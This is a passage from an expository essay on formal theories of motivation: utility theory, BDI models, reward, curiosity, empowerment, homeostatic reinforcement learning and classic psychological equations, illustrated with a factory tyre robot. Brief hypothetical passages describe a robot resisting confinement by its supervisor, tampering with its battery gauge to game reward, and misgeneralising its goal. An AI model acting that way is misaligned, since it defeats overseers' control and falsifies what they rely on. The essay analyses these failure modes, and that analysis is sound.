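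Suppose that fitting tyres now gives the robot a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of a breakdown worth −50. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Recharging first is worth 6, so the robot should recharge. If the risk of a breakdown were below 1 in 15, it should fit tyres instead.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that shows when such numbers exist. It concerns an agent's preferences between prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. *A* ≻ *B* means that the agent prefers *A*, and *A* ≽ *B* that it either prefers *A* or is indifferent. The usual version has four axioms:

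| Axiom | Condition | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*, or both | Given any two prospects, it prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C* | If it prefers fitting a tyre to recharging and recharging to pausing, it prefers fitting a tyre to pausing. |
| Continuity | If *A* ≻ *B* ≻ *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is better than *B*, and another is worse | It will risk a breakdown to fit a tyre if the risk is small enough, but not if it is large enough. |
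| Independence | If *A* ≻ *B*, then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≻ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for any *p* between 0 and 1 | If it prefers recharging to pausing, it still does when there is an equal chance that a power cut will prevent either one. |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

The proof builds the numbers out of the preferences. Let a fitted tyre be worth 10 and a breakdown −50. Suppose the robot finds recharging for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 14/15 chance of the tyre and a 1/15 chance of the breakdown. Recharging must then be worth 14/15 × 10 + 1/15 × (−50), which is 6. The 6 is therefore just a record of which gamble the robot would swap for a recharge.

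The choice of 10 and −50 was also arbitrary. If we instead give the breakdown a utility of 0 and the tyre a utility of 1, recharging is worth about 0.93 and fitting tyres now is worth 0.9, so the robot makes the same choices as before. The theorem lets us choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of −50 therefore does not measure how much a robot minds breaking down, and we can't use these numbers to say that one robot minds it more than another.

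The axioms also do not favour any particular preferences. If a second robot had the same utilities but valued a breakdown at only −20, fitting tyres would have an expected utility of 7 and this robot would carry on working. Both robots satisfy all four axioms. The theorem converts their preferences into numbers, but it does not explain whether one is more averse to breakdowns because of its maker, its training or a fault.

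Expected utility does not explain how preferences change either. The robot values recharging more at 10 per cent than at 80. A decision theorist can treat these as different outcomes with different utilities, but somebody still has to supply both numbers. A drive such as *h* = 1 − *b*/*B* gives a rule for how the value of charging rises as the battery empties. The two can work together, with drives providing the values and expected utility weighing them against the risks, but only the drives would explain what motivates the robot. In machines that learn from reward, the designers choose the reward, so we still have to explain their choice.

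### Does an advanced agent have to maximise utility?

The usual argument for treating the axioms as a law of behaviour for capable agents is that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Suppose a trader who has an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. He ends up with an apple again, three pence poorer, and could repeat the same trades. On this argument, a sufficiently advanced AI would not let anyone exploit it this way, so it must satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility, whatever is going on inside it.

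Bales thinks the argument fails at every step. First, it needs each axiom to protect the agent from a guaranteed loss, and nobody has shown this for continuity. An agent could violate continuity if it would pay a penny to avoid the risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or far smaller. The agent isn't sure to lose, because it gets a slightly lower risk in return, even if paying may seem excessive. Bales thinks a capable system might come to behave like this. For example, an AI that counted suffering in proportion to the number of people affected might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it.

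The argument also assumes that developers and competition will remove every exploitable preference from an advanced system. Company boards give us reason to doubt this. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer *X* to *Y*, Bob and Carol prefer *Y* to *Z*, and Carol and Alice prefer *Z* to *X*. If they decide by majority vote, their board prefers *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z* and *Z* to *X*, like the trader with his fruit. Many boards vote this way, and competition has not forced them to stop. Greater intelligence may not make preferences more consistent either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because subtler preferences are harder to keep consistent.

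An inconsistent preference harms an agent only if somebody discovers it and can exploit it. Consistency is also poor protection against exploitation, since fraudsters usually give people false information, and no axiom prevents that. The effort spent on becoming consistent could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. If an agent describes the world in fine detail, working out the best action by the full expected utility formula can take more computation than any machine could do. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete consistency probably outweigh its benefits. He accepts only that the threat of exploitation will push advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often.

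Even this weaker conclusion might help the factory's shift manager, who could treat the robots as rough maximisers and predict how many will charge when the risk of breakdowns rises. But the manager would need to know the robots' utilities, which the argument from exploitation doesn't provide.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In fact, without some limit on what the utilities can be, describing an agent as a maximiser predicts nothing. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a simple construction. Take any agent and write down what it would do after every possible history *h* of the world. Then define its utility function like this:

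*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Under this utility function, the agent scores 1 at every step and would score less if it behaved any other way, so it maximises utility perfectly whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither pursues anything in the ordinary sense, and nobody could exploit them, because it is unclear what they would count as a loss.

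Bales explains the fruit trader's behaviour in the same way. Perhaps the trader values a banana above an apple at one o'clock, a carrot above a banana at two, and an apple above a carrot at three. If so, each trade was an improvement, and he violated no axiom. Describing outcomes more finely makes it easier to reconcile any behaviour with the axioms.

Even given Shah's construction, the theorem is informative about an agent that really has preferences and probabilities, particularly if the outcomes are states of the world, such as how many cars have tyres at the end of the shift, rather than complete histories. But it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have such preferences. Shah thinks a system could in principle predict the world accurately without using its predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build one, but the theorem doesn't cover what people would build.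 He also expects that a system that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple to fit in storage.

We can write down Shah's function only once we know everything the agent would do, so the shift manager can't learn anything new from it as a theory of motivation. To do that, the manager would have to commit to a utility function in advance, say one that depends only on tyres fitted and breakdowns, and see whether it predicts next month's charging. Inferring utilities from behaviour faces the same difficulty, since many functions fit the same behaviour. Bales likewise thinks that a utility model becomes informative only when we add substantive assumptions about what the agent is likely to value. He suggests that which goals an AI has, if any, may sometimes matter more than whether it fits the formalism.

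### What intention adds

An agent that worked out the best action from scratch at every moment would also have trouble finishing anything. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people avoid this by forming intentions, which he thought could not be reduced to desires and beliefs. For example, you can want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to spend it at home, but you can't sensibly intend to do both.

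An intention settles what you will do and shapes your later reasoning. If you intend to go to the cinema, you have to work out how to get there, you stop considering dinner invitations for the same time, and you don't reconsider every few minutes without a reason. Suppose the tyre robot has two equally good chargers at equal distances. Both have the same expected utility, so expected utility gives it no basis for choosing between them. Once the robot intends to use the left one, it can plan a route and tell the other robots that the right one is free.

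Computer scientists turned this idea into belief-desire-intention models, or BDI models, which represent an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), defined commitment in a formal logic. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if:

- it believes that *p* is not true now
- it has the goal that *p* be true later
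- it will not give up this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* can never be true.

An agent then intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done it, believing just beforehand that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the robot means to recharge but someone shoves it onto the dock, it has not carried out its intention. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker commitment that an agent can drop when the reason for it disappears, for example when the foreman cancels the order.

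Their paper opens with a household robot whose manufacturer repeatedly fails to make it handle commitments properly. The first version agrees to fetch a beer and then decides to do something else. The next brings the beer even after its owner has told it not to bother. The final version smashes its owner's last bottle of beer on the way, which ends its commitment because it can no longer deliver the beer. A rule about when to drop a goal would not prevent this by itself. The robot's goals also have to be consistent, so that while it is committed to delivering the beer, it can't choose a course of action that it believes will destroy the beer.

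Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), compared several degrees of commitment. If the tyre robot is blindly committed to recharging, it keeps that intention until it believes that it has recharged, even if the dock has been destroyed. If its commitment is single-minded, it also gives up when it no longer believes that recharging is possible. An open-minded robot keeps the intention only as long as recharging is still one of its goals. Two robots with identical desires could therefore behave differently, and the staff might well describe one of them as stubborn.

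BDI models thus give more information than a bare utility function about how an agent pursues a goal over time, but they don't explain any better where its desires come from. Rao and Georgeff's logic represents an agent's desires as the possible courses of events it would like, and requires them to fit with its beliefs and intentions. It doesn't explain why the agent likes those courses of events and not others. In the working systems that grew out of this research, a programmer typically writes a library of plans and specifies which events trigger them. For instance, the programmer might decide that a low battery matters and make it trigger a plan for recharging, leaving the robot to decide when and how to charge.

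### Everyday psychology in first-order logic

Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* aims to formalise how people think they think, rather than how they really do. A machine with such a theory could work out that somebody walking towards a light switch probably wants the light on. The theory consists of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", with added predicates such as *goal*, *believe* and *cause*.

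They build up their central axiom in steps. They start with the rule that if an agent wants *e*₂, and *e*₁ causes *e*₂, then the agent wants *e*₁. Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, so anyone who wants the light on wants to flip the switch. But people act on what they believe about causes, and they can be wrong, so Hobbs and Gordon replace the causal fact with the agent's belief in it. Next they add that wanting the light on is what causes the agent to want to flip the switch. Finally, they allow for exceptions, since there may be other ways to get light. Leaving out some detail, the result is:

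*goal*(*a*, *e*₂) and *believe*(*a*, *e*₁ causes *e*₂) and *etc* → *goal*(*a*, *e*₁)

This is the Humean pairing of a desire with a means-end belief, written as a rule of inference. It can be used to define trying and succeeding. An agent tries to achieve a goal when it carries out one of the goal's subgoals because it is a subgoal. If Pat wants to meet Chris but drives to the shop where Chris is for some other reason, Pat has not tried to meet Chris. An agent succeeds only if its trying also causes the result. Hobbs and Gordon imagine a student who studies for an exam and scores zero, but passes the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. The student tried to pass and did pass, but did not succeed in passing. A robot's supervisor could use the same distinction when the robot tries to fit a tyre but a human colleague puts it on the wheel.

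The rule is much weaker for predicting actions, because the term *etc* stands for whatever else has to be true for the agent to choose this means, and Hobbs and Gordon don't spell that out. They write that "the mystery of the agent's free choice intervenes". If the robot can raise its charge by going to the dock or by asking someone to change its battery, the axiom allows either as a subgoal. An expected-utility calculation would at least rank them, if somebody supplied the utilities.

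Hobbs and Gordon give every agent a single highest goal, which they call "Thriving", and all these subgoals serve it. They say this frees them from worrying about the "mysterious process" by which agents come to have goals, and lets them treat everything else as planning. They leave thriving undefined because people disagree so much about it. For most people it includes staying alive, but soldiers may think they thrive best when their country does, and die for it. A religious ascetic may choose a life of pain for the sake of eternal life.

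Leaving thriving undefined is sensible when describing how people explain each other, since any definition would misrepresent somebody. But it also means that the theory can accommodate any action. When someone does something that plainly harms them, Hobbs and Gordon suggest that we can see it as part of a plan based on false beliefs about what will make them thrive. Shah's twitching robot could be thriving by twitching, or could mistakenly believe that twitching will help it thrive. To predict what it would do next, we would need to know what thriving is for that robot, which the axioms leave undefined.

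## Can reward and curiosity serve as a theory of motivation?

Reinforcement learning seems to explain more about motivation than a utility function does, because the reward for one step changes what the agent does next time. If the tyre robot gets a reward of 1 for every tyre it fits and −50 for every breakdown, it will gradually learn to fit tyres without breaking down. Some researchers also compute reward from the agent's own state, including that of its body.

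Reward could therefore contribute to a theory of motivation by providing a way to state any goal and by explaining how an agent comes to have goals that nobody gave it.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. If it is true, a designer could specify any goal for the robot by choosing the right numerical reward for each step.

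In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They start from preferences and ask when a reward can represent them. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a robot saw and did in one shift. A goal is a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. The first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which guarantee a utility for each complete history. We can then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward could require a memory of the whole shift, whereas practical systems normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

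A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a single step, such as fitting one tyre, and let *A* and *B* be two ways the shift could continue afterwards. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

*u*(*t·A*) − *u*(*t·B*) = *γ*(*t*) [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

where *t·A* means *t* followed by *A*, and *γ*(*t*) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of both continuations may shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it. What the agent wants to happen next therefore can't depend on what it has just done. If the preferences satisfy all five axioms, the utility of a history breaks down into rewards for single steps:

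*u*(*t·h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) *u*(*h*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and *γ*(*t*) discounts later rewards. Conversely, if a goal violates any of the axioms, no Markov reward of this kind represents it.

Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. Suppose the factory wants as many tyres as possible, provided that the expected number of breakdowns is at most 0.1 per shift. Plan A fits 50 tyres with no risk, while plan B fits 100 with a 0.2 chance of a breakdown. Plan B is over the limit, so the factory prefers A. Now suppose that, whichever plan the factory picks, there is an equal chance that the robot will spend the shift in the workshop. Plan B's expected breakdowns fall to 0.1, which is within the limit, and it fits 50 tyres on average, compared with 25 for plan A. The factory now prefers B, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract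 example and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the factory's rule is bad, because time spent in the workshop shouldn't make a dangerous plan acceptable. That may be right, but people do set safety limits as average rates. The reply also changes the hypothesis from a claim about all goals to a claim about the goals a rational agent ought to have.

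### A task that no reward can express

The fifth axiom can fail even when there is no risk. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that a designer who knows what she wants a learner to do can't always convey it through reward alone. In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions and must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

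The tyre robot could face the same task. Suppose that on each round it visits two bays in turn and fits one tyre in each, using its left or right arm. To spread the wear, the foreman wants it to use each arm once per round, in either order. The robot can see only which bay it is in. Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the rewards for using the left and right arms in bay 1, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ the corresponding rewards in bay 2.

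| Arm in bay 1 | Arm in bay 2 | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | *L*₁ + *R*₂ |
| Right | Left | Yes | *R*₁ + *L*₂ |
| Left | Left | No | *L*₁ + *L*₂ |
| Right | Right | No | *R*₁ + *R*₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn *L*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₁ + *L*₂. The two unacceptable ones together earn the same four rewards, so whatever numbers the foreman picks, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If he gives 1 for the left arm in bay 1, 1 for the right arm in bay 2, and 0 otherwise, the first acceptable policy scores 2, but the second scores 0, while each unacceptable policy scores 1. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both bay 2 rewards by the same factor.

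The foreman can get round this by giving the robot a memory of which arm it used last and rewarding it for switching. Bowling and colleagues report that adding this memory to the state resolves the original example. What reward can express therefore depends on how much of the situation the agent's description includes, and somebody has to notice what that description leaves out.

Such failures also occur in randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random tasks for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given task or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single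 reward that works in all of them. If the foreman doesn't know which factory the robot will be sent to, he may therefore have no reward he can safely build in.

Even when a suitable reward exists, it represents a goal that somebody already had. Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers both the agent's preferences and the designer's but, like the utility theorem it builds on, doesn't explain where those preferences come from. Reinforcement learning research has mostly not addressed this question, in either biology or engineering. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that the vast majority of reinforcement learning theories don't deal with the physiological origins of reward.

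### Curiosity as progress

One way to fill the gap is to reward an agent for learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should store its whole history, keep trying to compress it, and receive a reward whenever the compression improves:

*r* = *C*(*p*ₒₗ𝒹, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₙₑ𝓌, *h*)

Here *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that a compressor *p* needs to encode the history *h*. A robot that has turned a wheel nut a thousand times could store every angle separately, or store a rule and its few exceptions. If its old compressor needed 10,000 bits and the new one needs 9,200, the robot's reward is 800. Both compressors have to encode the same history; otherwise the reward would also depend on how much new data had come in.

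Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, worked differently. They received reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. In 1991 he pointed out that this fails when the errors come from noise. An agent in front of a screen of random dots can never predict the next picture, so it is always surprised and has no reason to leave. Some hypothetical numbers show the difference:

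| What the robot watches | Error in the first hour | Error in the second hour | Reward for surprise, second hour | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A screen of random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A wheel nut turning | 80 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would stay with the screen, whereas one rewarded for progress would study the nut until it had nothing more to learn about it, then look for something else. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains why we don't want to hear a song for the eleventh time in a row, or one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. He extends it to science, art and jokes. He acknowledges that his evidence about people is largely anecdotal, and suggests testing whether they enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest.

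Rewarding progress doesn't entirely solve the problem of noise. A neural network with spare capacity could memorise some of the random dots it has recorded. It would then encode the recording better and earn a reward without learning anything that helps it predict the next picture. In the ideal version of the theory, the memorised dots would lengthen the compressing program and cancel the gain, but working systems only approximate that ideal.

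The formula also leaves much of the agent's character to the designer, who has to choose the compressor, how it improves and whether to penalise computing time. A compressor that searches for statistical patterns would treat the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate them. Two robots with the same curiosity formula but different compressors could therefore find different things interesting. The designer must also decide how to combine curiosity with the reward for fitting tyres. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past is worth having, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may be harmful, as it could be if a robot drove off the loading dock to learn about falling.

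In return, the agent can produce goals that nobody listed in advance. In Schmidhuber's 1997 system, two opposing modules proposed experiments in the form of programs and bet on the results. If one module accepted the other's bet, the system ran the experiment and the loser gave its stake to the winner. Each module therefore gained by finding experiments whose results it could predict and its opponent could not. Luck and d'Inverno's robot can only retrieve goals from a store, so Schmidhuber's system comes much closer to generating them.

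### Keeping options open

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the amount of influence that an agent could have over what it later senses. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original definition as

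*E* = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *O*ₙ)

where *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the agent's next *n* actions and *O*ₙ is what it observes after them. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions and the observation carry about each other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions, including at random.

When each action has only one possible result, an agent that can reach any of *N* distinguishable states has log₂ *N* bits of empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. Suppose the tyre robot stands on a grid and can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. In the middle of the floor it can reach five states, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three states and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it chose among the five actions with equal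 probability in the corner, it would stay put three times in five, and its actions would convey only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it must choose its actions so that the three results are equally likely.

A robot that sought high empowerment would head for the middle of the floor. It would also recharge without needing a hunger drive, because with a flat battery none of its actions would change anything and its empowerment would be zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. By the same reasoning, the robot would try to avoid being shut in a storeroom, even if its supervisor had a good reason to put it there.

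Once the robot reaches the middle of the floor, though, it has no reason to do anything more, such as fit a tyre, because empowerment measures only what an agent could bring about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to a person acting alongside a robot, uses the choice of actions that achieves the maximum only to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. Empowerment also does not make an agent explore. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with many options would be perfectly satisfied even if it knew little about its surroundings, so they regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

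The result also depends heavily on the horizon, the number of steps *n* that the designer chooses. Suppose the robot can start either in the middle of a closed room of three cells by three or at a point in a long corridor one cell wide. With a horizon of one step, it can reach five cells in the room and three in the corridor, so the room is better. With a horizon of five steps, it can reach all nine cells of the room (3.17 bits) but eleven cells of the corridor (3.46 bits), so the same formula would now lead it to choose the corridor.

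The designer also chooses what the agent senses. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If it selects position, the robot will seek open floor, and if it selects the state of the wheels, the robot might stay near the cars. According to the paper, the single-agent definition does not extend directly to agents that affect each other, as the twenty factory robots do.

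### Needs and set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. They revive an older idea, associated with the psychologist Clark Hull, that animals learn to do whatever reduces their drives. Each bodily variable *h*ᵢ, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point *s*ᵢ. The drive is the distance of the body's state from all its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

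*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)¹ᐟᵐ

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

When *m* and *n* are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 60 units short of energy and 20 units short of water. Its drive is √(60² + 20²) = 63.2. If it eats and drinks until the deficits are 30 and 10, its drive falls to √(30² + 10²) = 31.6, so the reward is 63.2 − 31.6 = 31.6. Eating far past the set point would raise the drive again and count as a punishment.

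Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted total of these rewards also minimises its discounted total deviation from the set points. This holds only with discounting. Suppose one route takes the drive from 60 to 30 to 0, and another leaves it at 60 for a step before reducing it to 0. Without discounting, the agent earns 60 on either route. If it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, it earns 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 on the first and 0 + 0.9 × 60 = 54 on the second, so it prefers to recover sooner.

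Keramati and Gutkin's theory can explain some behaviour that puzzled earlier drive theorists. In one experiment, rats received a cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm up before there was any deficit to correct. Simulated agents learn the same response, because warming up early reduces the later drop in temperature. This result was already known, so the simulation shows only that the theory can produce it. The theory also yields new predictions, for example that an animal will press a lever in a brief burst when each press suddenly delivers less food.

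Another of their simulations tests whether an agent must come close to death to learn what is dangerous. The agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. These results are encouraging, but they depend partly on the steps being small and reversible. A robot that can drain its battery in one long trip may not get the chance to learn to avoid such trips.

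The exponents matter as well as the set points. With straight-line distance and a single need, reducing a shortfall from 60 units to 50 is as rewarding as reducing it from 20 to 10, though food is usually more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this effect of hunger, and an aversion to risk, by requiring *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the first reduction gives a reward of 1,100 and the second 300.

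The choice of units can even reverse the agent's priorities. Suppose the tyre robot is 60 units short of charge and 20 degrees too hot, and uses straight-line distance. Halving its charge deficit earns a reward of 27.2 and cooling down completely earns 3.2, so it recharges. If an engineer records temperature in tenths of a degree, the temperature deficit becomes 200. Recharging then earns 6.6 and cooling down earns 148.8, so it cools down instead. The smaller unit has given temperature more weight, perhaps without the engineer noticing.

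Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, trained simulated robots on a single energy drive of this kind, with three rates of energy use and two environments. In one version, the robots also received a reward for "pleasure", a fixed amount for each place where they could recharge. Pleasure had the most effect on robots that used energy slowly, and robots whose survival was at risk ignored it. This balance is sensible, but the programmers decided in advance how pleasant each place would be.

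Homeostatic reward applies only to needs that have a set point. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge. Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, has instead gone further into nutrition.

### Which formula should the robot have?

Each of these formulas is exact enough to implement. Each can also lead an agent to do things nobody specified, but those things differ from formula to formula. Suppose the tyre robot has an idle hour and a half-empty battery.

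| Source of reward | What the robot would probably do | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | Experiment with wheel nuts | The compressor, how it improves, the weight of curiosity against tyres |
| Empowerment | Wait where it can go anywhere | The horizon, which sensors count, how finely to distinguish states |
| Drive reduction | Recharge to the set point | Set points, units, exponents, the discount |

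The mathematics doesn't determine which of these robots to build. A designer who wants all three motives has to decide how many bits of empowerment are worth a unit of charge. Evolution may have made these choices for animals, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it tuned each species' set points and exponents. A robot's designer makes them, whether deliberately or by accident. The formulas are therefore better described as theories of particular motives than as a theory of motivation in general.

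Reward and curiosity also don't explain how an agent should organise the many goals it might generate over a long life. Yang's (2023) survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, calls formalising and quantifying motivations a significant challenge. It describes building hierarchies of goals for open-ended learning as an open research problem, especially when the possible situations are continuous and ambiguous.

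### What a trained agent ends up pursuing

Even if the designer chooses a good reward, the trained agent may not pursue it. During training, reward determines how the learning algorithm changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does. Afterwards, the policy can work without reward. Berto and colleagues' robots, for example, need the reward for reducing a drive only while they are learning, and then follow the resulting policy.

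Many policies can earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. Abel and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can make one score higher than the other. Suppose every charger in the tyre robot's factory has a green lamp above it. One policy might take the robot to whatever charges its battery, and another to the nearest green lamp. Both earn full reward. If the owner moves the robot to a building where green lamps mark the emergency exits, the first policy takes it to a charger, and the second takes it to an exit, where its battery runs out and it blocks the way. Which policy the robot has learned may depend on which was easier to learn, and we can't tell from the record of its rewards, which is the identifiability problem again.

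The robot might also have learned to pursue the reward signal itself. It would then tamper with its battery gauge if that were an easier way to raise the reading than charging. Or it might have learned only a routine, such as turning left after the second bay and driving ten metres, with no goal that would still guide it if the floor plan changed. In the old factory, all of these robots could behave the same way.

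Animals offer a partial parallel. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach, though both relieve thirst. They propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much an outcome will reduce a need, and computes the reward from that estimate. This method works well as long as the sensations are a reliable guide. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, and animals still seek it. When Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for very tasty food to their model, the simulated animal eats past its set point and stays above it.

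The robot with the green lamps already had the right reward. Designers can also choose the wrong reward, which is a different problem. Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves, and they wanted it to be extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, the ordinary reward produced policies that on average came close to what they wanted but didn't quite match it, while a reward computed from the acceptable policies quickly produced a match. The better reward fixed the behaviour because they trained and judged the agent in the same grid.

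More varied training would help, as would letting the robot keep learning. After a few failed attempts to charge at an emergency exit, it would probably stop going there. But it would correct itself only after making the mistake, and many systems stop learning before deployment. Before moving the robot, its owner could shift one green lamp away from its charger and see where the robot goes.

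## What equations has psychology written for motivation?

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull, whose idea of drive reduction Keramati and Gutkin revived, used a small set of equations to try to explain animal behavior. Later psychologists wrote equations for why people take on some tasks, put off others and give up. A designer can choose a robot's reward freely, but these equations describe creatures that already exist, so experiments can show that the equations are wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L* quotes Hull's belief that a clear formulation, even if mistaken, leads to the right one faster than a "pussyfooting statement" that is hard to refute.

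### Drive times habit

Hull's main equation, as given in *Kenneth Spence*, a page about one of his students, is

reaction potential = *D* × *H*

Reaction potential is how strongly the animal tends to make a particular response. *D* is drive, the arousal that comes from states such as hunger and thirst. *H* is habit strength, or how strongly a stimulus and a response are associated. It grows as the response is rewarded more often in the presence of the stimulus (Ormrod, 2008). Because Hull multiplies *D* by *H*, a well-trained rat with no drive won't press the lever, and neither will a starving rat that has never learned to.

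Hull's drive multiplies the strength of every habit by the same amount. Suppose someone is learning a list of syllables, and the habit of giving the right one has a strength of 0.8 and the habit of giving a wrong one has a strength of 0.3. Doubling the drive from 1 to 2 widens the right answer's lead from 0.5 to 1. But if the syllables are easy to confuse, the wrong habit may be stronger, say 0.5 against 0.4, and doubling the drive then doubles the wrong answer's lead. So if anxiety is a drive, it should help people with easy lists and hinder them with hard ones.

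Spence and two colleagues found this pattern in 1956, and many others replicated it. But Revelle (2019), in the lecture slides *Approach Motivation*, argues that all these experiments had the same flaw. People had to guess each syllable before seeing it, so those with the hard list could also see that they were doing badly. In 1971 Weiner and Schneider separated difficulty from feedback. They gave people either an easy list, with syllables like PAK, BIM and MOT, or a hard one, with syllables like HOV, VOV and RIV, and told them they were doing either better or worse than others. Revelle concludes that the feedback, rather than the difficulty, probably explains the original result, so Hull's equation predicted the data correctly but perhaps for the wrong reason.

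### The pull of a challenge

John Atkinson's model of 1957 includes what a person expects to happen. It gives the strength of someone's tendency to approach a task as

*T*ₛ = *M*ₛ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A task's pull is the product of *M*ₛ, the person's motive to achieve, *p*, their own estimate of the chance of success, and 1 − *p*, the incentive, which is higher for harder tasks because succeeding at them is more satisfying. With a motive of 1, a task with even odds has a pull of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a task with a 90% chance of success has a pull of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A tyre robot that ran on this formula alone would therefore be unsuitable for a factory, because it would prefer wheels on which it failed half the time.

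People also fear failure, and failing at an easy task is more embarrassing. Atkinson gives this fear its own motive, *M*ₐ, and subtracts it:

*T* = (*M*ₛ − *M*ₐ) × *p* × (1 − *p*) + other reasons

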